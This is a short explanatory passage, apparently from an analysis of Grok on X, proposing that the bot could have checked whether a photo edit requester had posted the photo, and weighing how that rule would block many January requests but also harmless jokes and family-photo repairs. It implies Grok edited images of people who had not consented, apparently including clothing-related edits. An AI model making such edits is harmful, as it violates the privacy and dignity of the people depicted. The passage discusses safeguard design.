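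Unlike a standalone chatbot, Grok on X could have checked whether the person requesting an edit had also posted the photograph. People sometimes post pictures of others, so this wouldn't prove consent, but a rule against editing people in photographs that someone else posted would have blocked many of the requests in January, whatever clothing they mentioned. It would also have blocked harmless jokes and repairs to old family pictures, unless the original poster could allow them.
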